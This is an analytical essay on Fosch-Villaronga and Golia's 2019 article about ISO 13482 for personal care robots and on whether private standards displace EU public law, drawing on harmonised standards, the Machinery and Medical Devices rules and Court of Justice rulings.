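# Fosch-Villaronga and Golia on private robot standards and public law

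## Robot safety standards, the law and the 2019 article

Laws made by public authorities and technical standards written by private or partly public organisations both bear on whether a robot is safe to sell. In *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) asked how far standards alone should govern robots. They argued that neither standards alone nor legislation as it stood was enough, and that robots need a mixed model combining the two.

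Fosch-Villaronga and Golia argue that legislation protects a broad range of interests, from privacy to compensation for damage, but lawmakers write it in abstract terms and often misjudge the technology. They say a standard gives engineers specific requirements, but it is formally voluntary, it tends to serve a single value (physical safety, in the case of robots), and the companies with the technical knowledge have the most say in its text. The article therefore closes with three proposals for bringing technical knowledge into lawmaking and public values into standards. Its most closely examined example is *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482:2014), the safety standard for personal care robots published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva.

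Both authors are legal scholars. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga was then at Queen Mary University of London and has since moved to Leiden University; Angelo Golia was at the University of Salerno. According to a note on the first page, Fosch-Villaronga mainly wrote the survey of robot standards and robot laws, and the first proposal, which is to collect companies' impact assessments in shared databases. Golia mainly wrote the theory of how standards relate to law, and the second and third proposals, which are to review laws with the people they affect and to make codes of conduct binding. The division is slightly noticeable, because the theoretical part relies on systems theory, a sociological school that treats law, science and the economy as separate systems, each with its own logic, while the survey grows out of Fosch-Villaronga's earlier work on care robots.

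The article also discloses funding from Microsoft. Fosch-Villaronga belonged to the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, a collaboration between Queen Mary and the University of Cambridge, and takes responsibility for the views expressed. A technology company has an interest in who writes the rules for robots, but such a funder would be unlikely to want the article's conclusion that industry-led standards protect users too little.

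### What a standard is and how ISO makes one

Fosch Villaronga and Golia take their definition of a standard from ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. A standard is a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, which its makers agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. The definition does not make the document binding or require the approving body to answer to voters. Standard-setting bodies draw their authority mainly from expertise. The article calls those that take public money but govern themselves "hybrid".

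ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Its members develop standards through more than 250 active technical committees, on subjects from soap to spacecraft. Each national body can choose to join a committee as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer, which can only comment. The experts who draft the standards usually have practical knowledge of the field.

A draft starts in a small working group. The group's parent committee may comment or vote on it, and can circulate successive versions until its members agree on the technical content (Standards Norway, 2024). Committees sometimes skip this stage. The draft then goes to all of ISO's national members, who have twelve weeks to vote and comment. They are meant to gather the views of interested parties in their own countries first.

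To approve a draft at this point, ISO requires a two-thirds majority among the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast may be negative. If all 24 participating members of a committee vote, together with 16 other national bodies, the draft passes when at least 16 of the 24 are in favour and at most 10 of the 40 are against. Consensus in ISO's sense is therefore some way short of unanimity. Only national bodies vote, so a patients' group or a consumer association has to work through one of them. A final draft may follow for formal approval. ISO's *Robotics*, the intended replacement for the 2014 standard, was at that stage in mid-2026.

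### From an ISO text to a harmonised standard

An ISO standard has no special standing in European Union law when ISO publishes it. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, must first adopt it as a European standard. ISO and CEN agreed in 1991 to avoid duplicating each other's work, so a committee of either organisation can prepare a text for the members of both to vote on. CEN approved ISO's text on personal care robots unchanged on 4 January 2014, as EN ISO 13482:2014. The national standards bodies of 33 countries then had to adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard by August 2014.

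A European standard becomes a *harmonised* standard when CEN, or another European standards organisation, adopts it at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. When the article appeared, the law in force for machines was the 2006 Machinery Directive, and the Commission had made its request by letter in December 2006. A harmonised standard has legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

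The European Commission can use that last act to limit a standard's legal effect. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) lists several hundred machinery standards and records its objection to one of them, on forestry machines. The standard allowed a first step up to 700 millimetres high on certain vehicles, where 550 was the norm, and the Commission concluded that people might slip or fall. It published the reference with a restriction, so builders who rely on the standard get no legal benefit on those points.

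This benefit is the presumption of conformity. For example, a company might design a wheeled robot that carries trays from the kitchen to an armchair, and want to sell it in the EU.

1. The company starts with the law. The Machinery Directive lays down essential health and safety requirements, which are binding and mostly general. One of them, for instance, is that a machine must accommodate differences in its operators' physical dimensions. The directive leaves open how a tray-carrying robot should do so.
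2. The company looks for a harmonised standard that covers its robot and has a reference in the Official Journal. Suppose that EN ISO 13482 qualifies. (Whether it ever did is a matter of dispute.)
3. Its engineers build the robot to the standard's requirements, which are the clauses worded with "shall", as distinct from the recommendations worded with "should". They test the robot and keep the evidence.
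4. The company declares that the robot conforms to the directive and puts it on sale. From here on the authorities must presume that the robot meets the essential requirements which the standard covers. An inspector who doubts it has to show where the robot falls short.
5. The presumption stops where the standard stops. If the robot has a camera and sends pictures to a server, data protection law applies exactly as it would have done anyway. The European edition of ISO's text carries a warning that other EU directives may apply to the same product.

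The company could also ignore the standard, which is legally voluntary. EU law lets manufacturers prove compliance by any other technical means, but they must then show for themselves that they meet each requirement, which is usually more expensive than following the standard.

The type of standard also affects how much of a presumption a manufacturer gets. Type A standards set out basic concepts for all machinery, and the European Commission does not consider them enough on their own for a full presumption. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety, such as noise or a particular guard, across many machines. Type C standards give detailed requirements for one group of machines. ISO 13482 is a type C standard, and it prevails where it differs from a type A or type B standard.

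### Why personal care robots needed a standard of their own

Until 2014, safety standards for robots dealt chiefly with industrial machines. The main one, ISO 10218, was written for robots that repeat a task in a well-defined place. It protected people largely by keeping robots behind fences and minimizing their contact with workers.

Keeping people away from the machine cannot work when the machine has to be close to someone to be useful. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to support movement, is strapped to the body it might injure. A robot that carries a passenger has a person inside the space that a fence would enclose. Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Robot Policy*, trace the new standard to scholars and industry recognising this problem and recognising that the general machinery standards offered little concrete guidance for such robots.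 A household robot also operates around children, pets, loose rugs and untrained people, which a factory cell does not have to allow for.

### What ISO 13482:2014 contains

ISO defines a personal care robot as a service robot whose actions contribute directly to improving people's quality of life, "excluding medical applications". The standard names three types in particular:

- A *mobile servant robot* travels about and performs serving tasks in interaction with people, such as handling objects or exchanging information. The tray carrier is one.
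- A *physical assistant robot* supplements or augments a person's own physical abilities. Some are fastened to the user, as non-medical exoskeletons are. Others, such as powered walking aids, the user can take hold of and let go at will.
- A *person carrier robot* transports people to a destination. It may have a cabin, a seat or a support for standing, and it may carry pets or luggage too.

In place of the fence, the standard describes zones around the robot that can move and change shape as it does. The outer boundary is the *maximum space*, which covers everything the robot's moving parts and load could sweep through. Sensors watch a *monitored space*, which may reach further. If a child runs towards the tray carrier, the sensors first detect the child there. Once the child enters the *safeguarded space*, the robot has to respond, for example by slowing down or changing course. If the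 child enters the *protective stop space*, the robot comes to an orderly halt. Depending on the robot's purpose, the same protection can extend to domestic animals and property.

Zones are of little help when a robot is meant to touch people. For those cases ISO distinguishes *allowed contact*, which is any contact the manufacturer permits, from *unintended contact*, and defines limits on speed and force. A force limit is the most force that a given point on the robot may exert on a person without creating an unacceptable risk. Manufacturers of exoskeletons and person carriers must also consider how well the machine fits human anatomy, which varies considerably between users.

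The requirements fall under fifteen headings. Some would apply to any electrical appliance. These cover battery charging, stored energy, static electricity, electromagnetic interference, emissions, and parts that wear out. Others concern the human body, such as those on the robot's shape, the stress and posture its use imposes, and contact with moving components. Hazards from the robot's motion get the longest treatment, about eight pages. A few headings are specific to autonomous machines and cover wrong decisions the robot makes by itself, errors in locating itself, and people's failure to notice the robot.

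The manufacturer follows the same sequence for every hazard, set out in ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety. First, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong. An annex lists typical hazards, but the manufacturer may not treat the list as complete and has to examine each design afresh. This includes considering users' differing knowledge and physical condition, and people or animals that jump out in front of the robot. The manufacturer then estimates each risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Acceptable risk depends on the application and the intended use, so the manufacturer decides what is acceptable and has to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

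The manufacturer then reduces the risk in a fixed order. For battery charging, it starts with *inherently safe design*, using plugs and contacts that nobody can touch by accident while they are live. It then adds *protective measures*, such as a charger that supervises charging automatically and switches on its contacts only when the robot has docked. Finally, it provides *information for use* to tell the owner about any remaining risk. ISO uses this order because a safe shape or a low voltage is likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and owners may not follow the manual.

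Further clauses cover the control system, including how the robot stops, keeps its balance and limits its speed and force. The standard lists eight methods for checking compliance, including inspection, practical tests and examination of the circuit diagrams and software, and recommends which to use for each hazard.

ISO 13482 covers only earthbound robots, not those that fly or travel on water, and it does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. It also excludes toys, industrial robots, military robots and robots used by police or other public forces. ISO adds that the standard's safety principles may still be useful for these machines. The standard excludes medical devices too, although some can look much like personal care robots. An exoskeleton that helps someone climb the stairs at home can be a personal care robot. If a manufacturer sells a similar frame for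 rehabilitation after a stroke, it is a medical device, and the manufacturer has to turn to medical device law.

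## The case that private standards are displacing public lawmaking

For some years, exoskeleton makers could choose between ISO's standard for personal care robots and the rules for medical devices. Fosch Villaronga and Golia report that ISO's non-medical category, written by a private committee, pushed the industry into making two versions of similar machines. The Japanese company Cyberdyne, for example, had a medical and a non-medical version of its HAL exoskeleton. Some companies sought certification under the personal care standard because its requirements were more relaxed.

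Fosch-Villaronga and Golia see this as a small example of a general shift in which private and part-public bodies take over regulation that states used to handle.

### How voluntary rules come to bind

Fosch-Villaronga and Golia consider the traditional European idea of law out of date. Since the 17th century, Europeans have thought of law as the work of political bodies that hold a monopoly on legitimate force in a territory. Standards don't fit this idea, so lawyers call them *soft law*, a loose term for rules that no public authority directly enforces. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia draw on systems theory to argue that law has been splitting since the mid-20th century by function as well as by territory. Commerce, science, sport and the internet have each developed their own rules that cross borders. On this view, political law has lost some of its effectiveness, along with whole areas it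 used to regulate.

The argument then runs in four steps:

1. States need technical rules that they cannot easily produce. On subjects from finance to fisheries they often fail to agree on a treaty, and standards fill the space. Even at home, a government finds it cheaper to adopt a text that companies already use than to write a new one, and abandoning an established standard can cost an economy too much. The authors' example for robots is a resolution of the European Parliament from February 2017, which called on the Commission to keep working with ISO on harmonising technical standards and welcomed ISO's robotics committee.
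2. Producers have the most influence over the text. Standard-setting bodies usually consult widely and look for consensus. But the producers of a new technology are normally the only people with the know-how to write rules for it, and they can pay to keep attending. Consumer associations, human rights groups and the governments of developing countries have far fewer resources.
3. Companies cannot afford to ignore the result. Following a standard wins customers' trust, can be a condition of entering a market or bidding for a public contract, and makes it easier for products to work together. A company that stays outside risks losing all of this, and the authors think such losses usually work better as a sanction than formal legal penalties do. This is *hardening* driven by the market: no authority orders the company to comply, and it complies anyway.
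4. Public functions therefore pass to bodies without a democratic mandate, which states can influence only to some extent. Once such a body has a near monopoly in its field, it has even less need to justify itself to the people it left out.

Fosch-Villaronga later returned to accountability with Marco Giraudo, of the University of Turin's law department. Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo (2022), in *Innovation letter*, point out that the professionals who write standards are not elected and that standards bodies are not liable when their risk assessments prove wrong. A committee needs agreement only among its members, so it has little reason to spend effort on minorities who are not represented on it.

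### From influence to displacement

Producers plausibly dominate the drafting, but Fosch-Villaronga and Golia rely on earlier legal scholarship for this claim and do not count who sits on ISO's robotics committee or any other. Their worry would be well founded if company engineers filled nearly every seat, but if university researchers and safety inspectors held half of them, the complaint would have to be about something else, perhaps the absence of users. EU law requires European standards bodies to encourage consumers and other affected groups to take part, but that does not establish how many do.

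The evidence that private standards harden into binding rules is weaker. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia give no example of a robot maker that lost a market because it lacked an ISO 13482 certificate. Their theoretical section and their proposals are also in tension. In the former, they argue that ignoring a standard can hurt a company more than breaking the law. In the latter, they complain that adherence is voluntary, that certification agencies often check products inadequately and bear no responsibility, and that soft law attaches no consequences to violations.

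Both could be true of different standards. A hospital may well refuse to buy a robot without a recognised safety certificate, while few buyers are likely to ask whether the designer carried out an ethical risk assessment. But then someone has to show that each standard has hardened, and for ISO 13482 Fosch-Villaronga and Golia's closest evidence is the exoskeleton makers. Those companies wanted the certificate partly because it seemed to spare them the stricter medical device law, so that law shaped their choices as much as the standard did.

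A standard displaces lawmaking only if it governs matters that legislators once governed or can no longer take back. Even strong influence on lawmaking falls short of that. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia describe three ways law and standards can interact, and in two of them the legislator stays in charge. Under *rejection*, the legislator forbids the private rule or substitutes another. Under *coordination*, the legislator sets general principles and leaves the details to standard-setting bodies, as in the Machinery Directive. Only under *deference*, where legislation is silent about standards, do standard-setters work almost free of public constraint. Judges then decide how much weight a standard carries, for instance when they ask whether a company followed best practice.

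Fosch-Villaronga and Golia associate deference with new fields such as robotics. Yet ISO 13482 is an awkward example, since CEN adopted it as a European standard for machinery, the field they use to illustrate coordination. They even use the split between medical and personal care robots to illustrate rejection. They read the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices as overriding the split, so that an exoskeleton with both a medical and a non-medical version has to meet the medical requirements as well. They concede that lawmakers had other products in mind, such as contact lenses, and the regulation refers to devices with both purposes, which is not obviously the same as a product line with two versions. But if they are right, the legislator took back control of this question from ISO within three years.

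The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the first body to write rules supplies the vocabulary, categories and list of hazards from which later rule-makers start. Before 2014, legislators and standard-setters had both written little specifically about service robots, so ISO's committee entered a largely empty field and displaced nobody.

### What ISO 13482 leaves out

The standard's omissions matter if others build on it. Fosch Villaronga and Golia find several in the 2014 edition, which ISO has been slow to replace. ISO marked the text for revision in July 2021, held a vote on a draft second edition between August and November 2024, and registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In August 2026, ISO's record still listed the 2014 edition as the published edition. The 2024 draft therefore indicates where the committee is heading, but its wording may have changed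 since.

ISO never defines *personal care* itself, although the term is in the standard's name. Almost any useful household machine improves somebody's quality of life, so the maker of a robotic lawn mower could reasonably wonder whether the standard applied. The draft of the new text drops the category and covers service robots, whether stationary, mobile or worn, in "personal service" and "professional service", both of which it defines. It expressly leaves lawn mowers and cleaning robots to the standards that already cover them.

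The robot types also overlap with products covered by other rules. Fosch Villaronga and Golia object that a "wheeled passenger carrier" sounds like a wheelchair, which is a medical device, and that some mobile servants have therapeutic uses without counting as medical devices. ISO's committee has removed the clauses on person carriers from the draft second edition. This ends the confusion with wheelchairs, but once that edition replaces the first, the standard will have no requirements for companies to follow when they design passenger-carrying robots.

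The draft covers exoskeletons better. It now classifies them as *wearable robots* and devotes about ten pages to hazards such as putting the device on, taking it off, and injuring a joint by pushing it past its range of motion. The draft still excludes medical devices, so ISO has not settled how to treat an exoskeleton that could be either a wearable robot or a medical device.

The gap that affects safety most directly involves users who differ from a healthy adult. Fosch Villaronga and Golia find nothing in the standard on whether pregnant women can use leg exoskeletons, whether overweight patients need special safeguards, or whether people with epilepsy can use a mobile servant robot. They infer that a robot could be certified even if its maker had not considered any special requirements for such people.

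That goes somewhat too far, since the risk assessment that ISO requires must consider users' physical condition and anatomy. But ISO does not supply numerical limits. It acknowledged in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in a collision, and the pain tolerance research it pointed to concerned adults. A manufacturer therefore has to find and justify its own figure for how hard a robot may bump into a child or a frail 85-year-old, and two manufacturers may arrive at different figures.

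In a sentence that Fosch-Villaronga and Golia quote from the introduction to the 2014 edition, ISO suggested that future editions "might" include fuller data on children, elderly people and pregnant women. In a later note in the same document, ISO said that work on the figures was under way and that a future edition *would* include them. The introduction to the 2024 draft no longer mentions the idea, and none of the draft's headings names any of these groups, though ISO still tells manufacturers in a footnote to consider whether data on how fast people approach a machine suits the elderly and children. Fosch-Villaronga and Giraudo treated the promise as broken in 2022, when they wrote that a "subsequent edition" had left these groups out. ISO had published only one edition by then, so their verdict was premature, though it may turn out to be right.

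The last of these complaints is that ISO covers physical harm but neglects psychological harm. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia distinguish *certified safety*, which a manufacturer can demonstrate by meeting a standard, from *perceived safety*, which is how safe the user feels. Feeling unsafe can have physical consequences even when the robot is certified. For example, a patient who is afraid of falling may be unable to walk properly in an exoskeleton that has passed every test. Social robots may also affect people without touching them, and the law protects mental as well as physical integrity.

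Fosch-Villaronga and Golia admit that there was little research on psychological harm from robots, so it is hard to see what requirements a committee could have written in 2014. Their claim that the standard disregards cognitive aspects may be too strong, since the 2014 edition has about a page on stress, posture and usage. The corresponding clause of the draft covers physical and mental stress separately, with about a page on mental stress. Still, a page on stress would barely cover emotional attachment to a companion robot or the loneliness that might follow its removal.

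The draft goes further on privacy than the edition Fosch-Villaronga and Golia criticised. ISO lists a new clause on cyber security and data protection among the main changes, with measures for securing data and managing who has access to the robot. This weakens the charge that robot standards serve only one value. But the clause takes up barely two of the document's more than one hundred pages, and ISO still describes the scope as limited primarily to human safety. Liability and consumer rights, which Fosch-Villaronga and Golia also want robot rules to protect, remain outside that scope. They probably should, because an engineering committee should not decide who compensates an injured user.

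Together, the omissions make ISO 13482 a poor substitute for legislation on care robots, but they do not show that any government has used it as one.

### Ethics standards and the price of a copy

BSI, the British national standards body, told consumers that the personal care standard did not cover ethical issues and that further standards would. In 2016 it published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia count twenty ethical hazards and risks in it, grouped as societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The method comes from safety engineering. A designer lists possible ethical harms, such as a loss of privacy or dignity, and reduces the risk of each to an acceptable level. BSI published a revised edition in 2023.

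The IEEE, a professional association of engineers based in the United States, took a broader approach in *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first version also dates from 2016. Its chapters cover topics such as personal data, autonomous weapons, artificial superintelligence and embedding human values in autonomous systems. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia note that other scholars have cast doubt on that last aim, arguing that engineers cannot simply hard-code a concept like privacy. The IEEE then turned parts of the programme into formal standards, including two published in 2021. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 deals with the transparency of autonomous systems.

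These documents support the displacement argument more than ISO 13482 does. Once someone has measured what hurts, how hard a robot arm may press on a shoulder is largely a technical question, but citizens disagree about how much privacy an elderly person should give up in return for help at home, and engineers have no special authority to settle that. When a standard-setting body tells designers to reduce such a risk to an "acceptable" level under a voluntary guide, the company usually decides what is acceptable. However, companies probably face much less market pressure to follow these guides than to follow safety standards. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia also credit the IEEE with bringing experts from different fields into the drafting.

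Fosch-Villaronga and Golia also object that people have to pay to read many of these rules. ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for the 79 pages of the 2014 standard. BSI sells BS 8611 at different prices to members and non-members, while *Ethically Aligned Design* is free. They say the charges give the impression that soft law is being privatised, and ask whether standards should still cost money if society increasingly relies on them.

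The fee is trivial for a robot manufacturer. It is a bigger obstacle for a patients' group that wants to compare several standards, or for someone who wants to know whether the machine that hurt them met the rules. Standards bodies do need to pay for their work, and sales are one source of income. But that defence gets weaker as a standard gains legal effect, because people can normally read the law that governs them for free. (The EU's courts have since had to consider access to harmonised standards.)

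### Where lawmakers did worse

Standards have considerable advantages, and Fosch-Villaronga and Golia supply much of the evidence for them. ISO published its rules for personal care robots three years before the European Parliament adopted its 2017 resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Waiting to legislate may leave users without protection, but lawmakers have some excuse for it, since early on they do not know what a technology will do or whether it will ever leave the laboratory. A committee writing voluntary rules takes less risk, because a manufacturer with a better solution can depart from them.

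The resolution illustrates what can go wrong. In this non-binding text, the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil liability for robots. It referred to Asimov's laws, the fictional rules under which a robot may not harm a human being, and addressed them to designers, producers and operators, reasoning that nobody can convert them into machine code. It also called for robots to be reversible, so that a user could undo their last actions. This works in a text editor, but a robot cannot undo spilling hot soup on someone. Finally, the Parliament proposed an insurance scheme without settling which robots would need insurance.

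The difference in precision is clearest in the definitions of autonomy. The Parliament defined it as taking decisions and carrying them out "independently of external control or influence". ISO defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing", without human intervention, which implies that people intended the tasks. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia argue that the Parliament's wording suggests that nobody may be responsible for what a robot does, a gap the resolution then proposed to fill by giving some robots their own legal status as "electronic persons". They cite Joanna Bryson and two co-authors, who consider such a status "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome".

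Still, these mistakes were only in a request for legislation. The Commission replied that it needed to analyse the matter further, doubted whether the law needed a definition of a smart robot, and began evaluating the existing directive on defective products. The Parliament had also raised issues that ISO's committee had given little attention, including psychological harm, privacy and liability. Standard-setters are also slow to correct themselves, and ISO's first edition had still not been replaced twelve years after publication.

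Virginia's 2017 law on delivery robots, the first of its kind in the United States, does not fit the contrast between abstract laws and concrete standards. Such laws typically set a maximum weight and speed, forbid hazardous cargo, require visible contact details and make the robot give way to pedestrians. Much of this is specific enough for an engineer to work from. Fosch Villaronga and Golia criticise one provision, which gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and duties of a pedestrian", and connect it to the debate on legal personhood for machines. They seem to read too much into a traffic rule, since the same provision covers people riding bicycles and scooters on the pavement and is probably meant to settle who gives way to whom.

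Their other criticism is more damaging, but it also weakens their own argument. Starship, an Estonian company that makes delivery robots, helped to write the law, and Fosch-Villaronga and Golia warn that a law negotiated with a single party may benefit only a few. But a state legislature passed this law. It had the democratic mandate that ISO lacks, and it turned to the manufacturer for the same reason that standards committees do. Voters can at least remove legislators, which they cannot do to an ISO working group. Moving the drafting from a private committee to a parliament does not by itself reduce the producers' influence over the text, because the parliament still has to learn from someone how the robots work.

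## The case that public law keeps control

Defenders of the EU's system can accept that companies do much of the drafting and still deny that companies govern, because public bodies decide what legal effect a standard has. Legislators set the essential requirements, the European Commission decides which standards give a presumption of conformity with them, and manufacturers remain free to prove compliance in another way. On this view, a standards committee's work may well determine the outcome in practice, but the committee has no authority to make the legal decision.

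### How the Commission controls harmonised standards

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, the Commission consults interested groups and national governments, then sends a request with a deadline to CEN or another European standards body, which has a month to accept or decline. Once the standard is ready, the Commission and the standards body check it against the request. The Commission publishes the standard's reference only if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. A member state or the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission may then restrict or end the standard's legal effect.

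The same regulation contains the duty to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups, and it allows the EU to fund organisations that represent them. In 2022 the EU amended the regulation so that only delegates of national standards bodies take the main decisions on Commission requests. This mostly affected ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies themselves can vote.

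The European Commission does use these powers. Its *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024) for the Machinery Directive records many interventions besides the one on forestry machines. The Commission listed a standard for electric bicycles in March 2019, and in January 2023 it removed the presumption of conformity for extreme temperatures, fire, explosion and vibration. It accepted a standard for woodworking machines in 2019 with a reservation about guards that users could bypass too easily. It withdrew a standard for wood chippers altogether from January 2015.

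The same list shows how slow and blunt this control can be. A standard for quad bikes carried a full presumption for twelve years before the Commission excluded stability, uncontrolled movement and foreseeable misuse from it in April 2024, although these are important risks for a vehicle that can roll over. After withdrawing the wood chipper standard, the Commission listed no replacement until March 2021, so manufacturers went six years without a presumption. The Commission can reject all or part of a standard, but it has then usually had to wait for the committee to write a better one.

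### The status of ISO 13482

How far this applied to care robots depends on whether ISO 13482 was ever a harmonised standard. Relying on two studies from 2017, Fosch-Villaronga and Golia wrote in 2019 that the existing harmonised standards did not cover robots outside industry, and that manufacturers therefore did not know which standards to follow. In 2025, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues gave ISO 13482 as an example of a harmonised standard, without mentioning the earlier claim.

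The later paper is right. The European Commission lists EN ISO 13482:2014 as a type C standard that has given a presumption of conformity since 11 July 2014. The listing carries no restriction and, as of May 2024, had not been withdrawn. When the 2019 article appeared, the standard had been harmonised for four and a half years. Another standard for robots outside the factory, covering robotic lawnmowers, had been on the list since January 2016.

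The mistake weakens the picture of care robots as a field that public law had left to private bodies, because the Commission had formally accepted the main safety standard within months of its publication. But that acceptance also gave the standard more legal force than its critics realised. ISO itself had admitted that its data on children, pregnant women and frail users were incomplete, and the Commission could have attached a reservation about these groups but did not. Manufacturers still had to comply with the law despite these gaps.

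### Three relations between law and standards

Fosch-Villaronga and Golia take their three relations between law and standards (rejection, coordination and deference) from the legal scholar Ralf Michaels. They also accept a premise that helps their opponents, which is that judges and officials still need some provision of public law before they can give a private rule any legal relevance. The state therefore always controls whether private rules gain legal relevance, but its control over the content of those rules varies considerably.

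Rejecting a private standard leaves the state with the most control, but Fosch-Villaronga and Golia consider this increasingly rare. It also demands the most of lawmakers, who must know enough about the technology to write a rule to replace the private one.

Coordination can go further than the Machinery Directive's division between principles and details. Legislators may write a complete set of rules that applies only where no detailed standard exists, though Fosch Villaronga and Golia point out that this could let a standard depart from the public regulator's rules. Legislators may also incorporate a standard into national law by an express provision. If that provision refers to whatever edition is current rather than a particular one, the standards committee can change the law by revising its own text. The Commission's list names particular editions, so ISO's planned replacement for the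 2014 standard will give no presumption of conformity in the EU until the Commission publishes a reference to it.

Under deference, a standard is legally just a fact until a judge gives it weight, for instance when deciding whether a company acted in good faith. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia think this gives judges more power and standard-setters more freedom. A defender of public control would point out that judges are public officials and can find a standard inadequate. But a judge considers a robot only after it has hurt someone, and a court without engineers may struggle to explain why an international committee was wrong.

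The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, somewhat limits how far courts can defer to private standards. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a product broke a *mandatory* safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger this presumption by itself. Following one is not a complete defence either, because the directive excuses a manufacturer only where legal requirements themselves caused the defect. An ISO 13482 certificate would therefore be useful evidence for a robot maker, but the injured person could still win.

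### The exoskeleton with two versions

Fosch-Villaronga and Golia give the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation as an example of public law rejecting a private standard. They read Article 1(3) as applying the medical rules to both versions of Cyberdyne's HAL exoskeleton, including the non-medical one certified under ISO 13482.

The wording of Article 1(3) does not support them. It covers "devices with both a medical and a non-medical intended purpose", which must meet both sets of requirements. The regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. A single exoskeleton sold both for stroke rehabilitation and for lifting boxes in a warehouse would therefore have two purposes, while two models with separate labels and instructions would have one each, even if their motors and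 frames were nearly identical.

Fosch Villaronga and Golia address this gap by saying that it "seems logical" to treat medical and non-medical versions alike where they present similar risks. The concern is reasonable, but the regulation deals with similar risks in an annex, which lists six groups of products it covers despite their having no medical purpose, including cosmetic contact lenses, liposuction equipment and certain brain stimulators. Exoskeletons are not among the six. The Commission may add a group if its products resemble a medical device in their characteristics and risks, so it could bring non-medical exoskeletons under the medical rules. Until it does, the division that ISO's committee drew between medical and non-medical machines remains in place.

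But manufacturers cannot avoid the medical rules just by labelling a product non-medical. The regulation's definition of a medical device includes products intended to compensate for an injury or disability, and advertising counts as evidence of what a company intends. If Cyberdyne promoted its non-medical model as a way to help partly paralysed people walk, it would probably be selling a medical device, whatever the model's certificate. Public law therefore keeps control of the boundary between medical and non-medical products, through the definition of a medical device more than through Article 1(3).

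The same regulation requires a medical device that is also a machine to meet the Machinery Directive's essential requirements where these are more specific. The directive dates from 2006, but it does not need to mention later standards, because the Commission adds them by publishing references. It did so in April 2011 for ISO 12100, the 2010 standard on risk assessment. Fosch-Villaronga and Golia feared a gap because nobody had updated the directive to mention ISO 12100 or ISO 13482.

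### What the EU's courts decided

Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bear on whether public law keeps control of private standards. The earliest, *Fra.bo* (2012), concerned a certificate for copper water-pipe fittings rather than a harmonised standard. DVGW, a private German association, cancelled the certificate because Fra.bo, the Italian company that made the fittings, had not shown that they could pass a new 3,000-hour test. German law presumed that fittings with a DVGW certificate complied with national rules, and selling fittings without one was very difficult in practice. The Court held that in these circumstances DVGW had to respect the EU's rules on the free movement of goods, which normally bind states.

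Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite the case to support the view that harmonised standards are binding in practice. It supports the general point that access to a market can depend on a voluntary certificate. But the Court reached the opposite conclusion from the displacement argument. It held that because DVGW in effect controlled access to the German market, it came under public law, and a company it shut out could challenge it.

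*James Elliott Construction* (2016) dealt with harmonised standards directly. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and walls cracked because pyrite in the rock made it swell. The contract referred to an Irish standard that implemented a harmonised European one. The Court ruled that it could interpret the European standard because harmonised standards form part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but it worked within limits set by a directive, and the Commission "initiated, managed and monitored" the process. The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the ordinary law of sale.

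This judgment is probably the best authority for the view that public law keeps control, though the Court was describing the procedure and did not need to examine how closely the Commission reads each text. There are grounds to doubt that the Commission read ISO 13482 closely. CEN adopted ISO's text unchanged, and the Commission's request for machinery standards dated from 2006, more than seven years before ISO published the standard. The judgment can also support the critics, because if a harmonised standard is part of EU law, people outside the legislature are writing EU law. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report complaints that the system privatises matters that lawmakers ought to decide.

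In the third case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It left open whether copyright can protect such standards and did not order anyone to stop selling them.

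Since EN ISO 13482 is also on the Commission's list, the same reasoning should apply to it. A patients' group that cannot afford ISO's fee could ask the Commission for a copy and rely on the judgment if the Commission refused. This answers part of the complaint that soft law is becoming private property, but it gives the group no say in the standard's content.

### When standards are missing or inadequate

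Under the Machinery Directive, the Commission had few options if a committee produced a poor standard or none. The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces the directive from 20 January 2027 and lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself. These are technical rules that give manufacturers the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

Under the text adopted in 2023, this power is a fallback that the Commission can use only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have declined, missed the deadline or delivered something that does not meet the request. There must also be no published reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024) added a separate route for emergencies in the internal market, and that route has applied since 29 May 2026.

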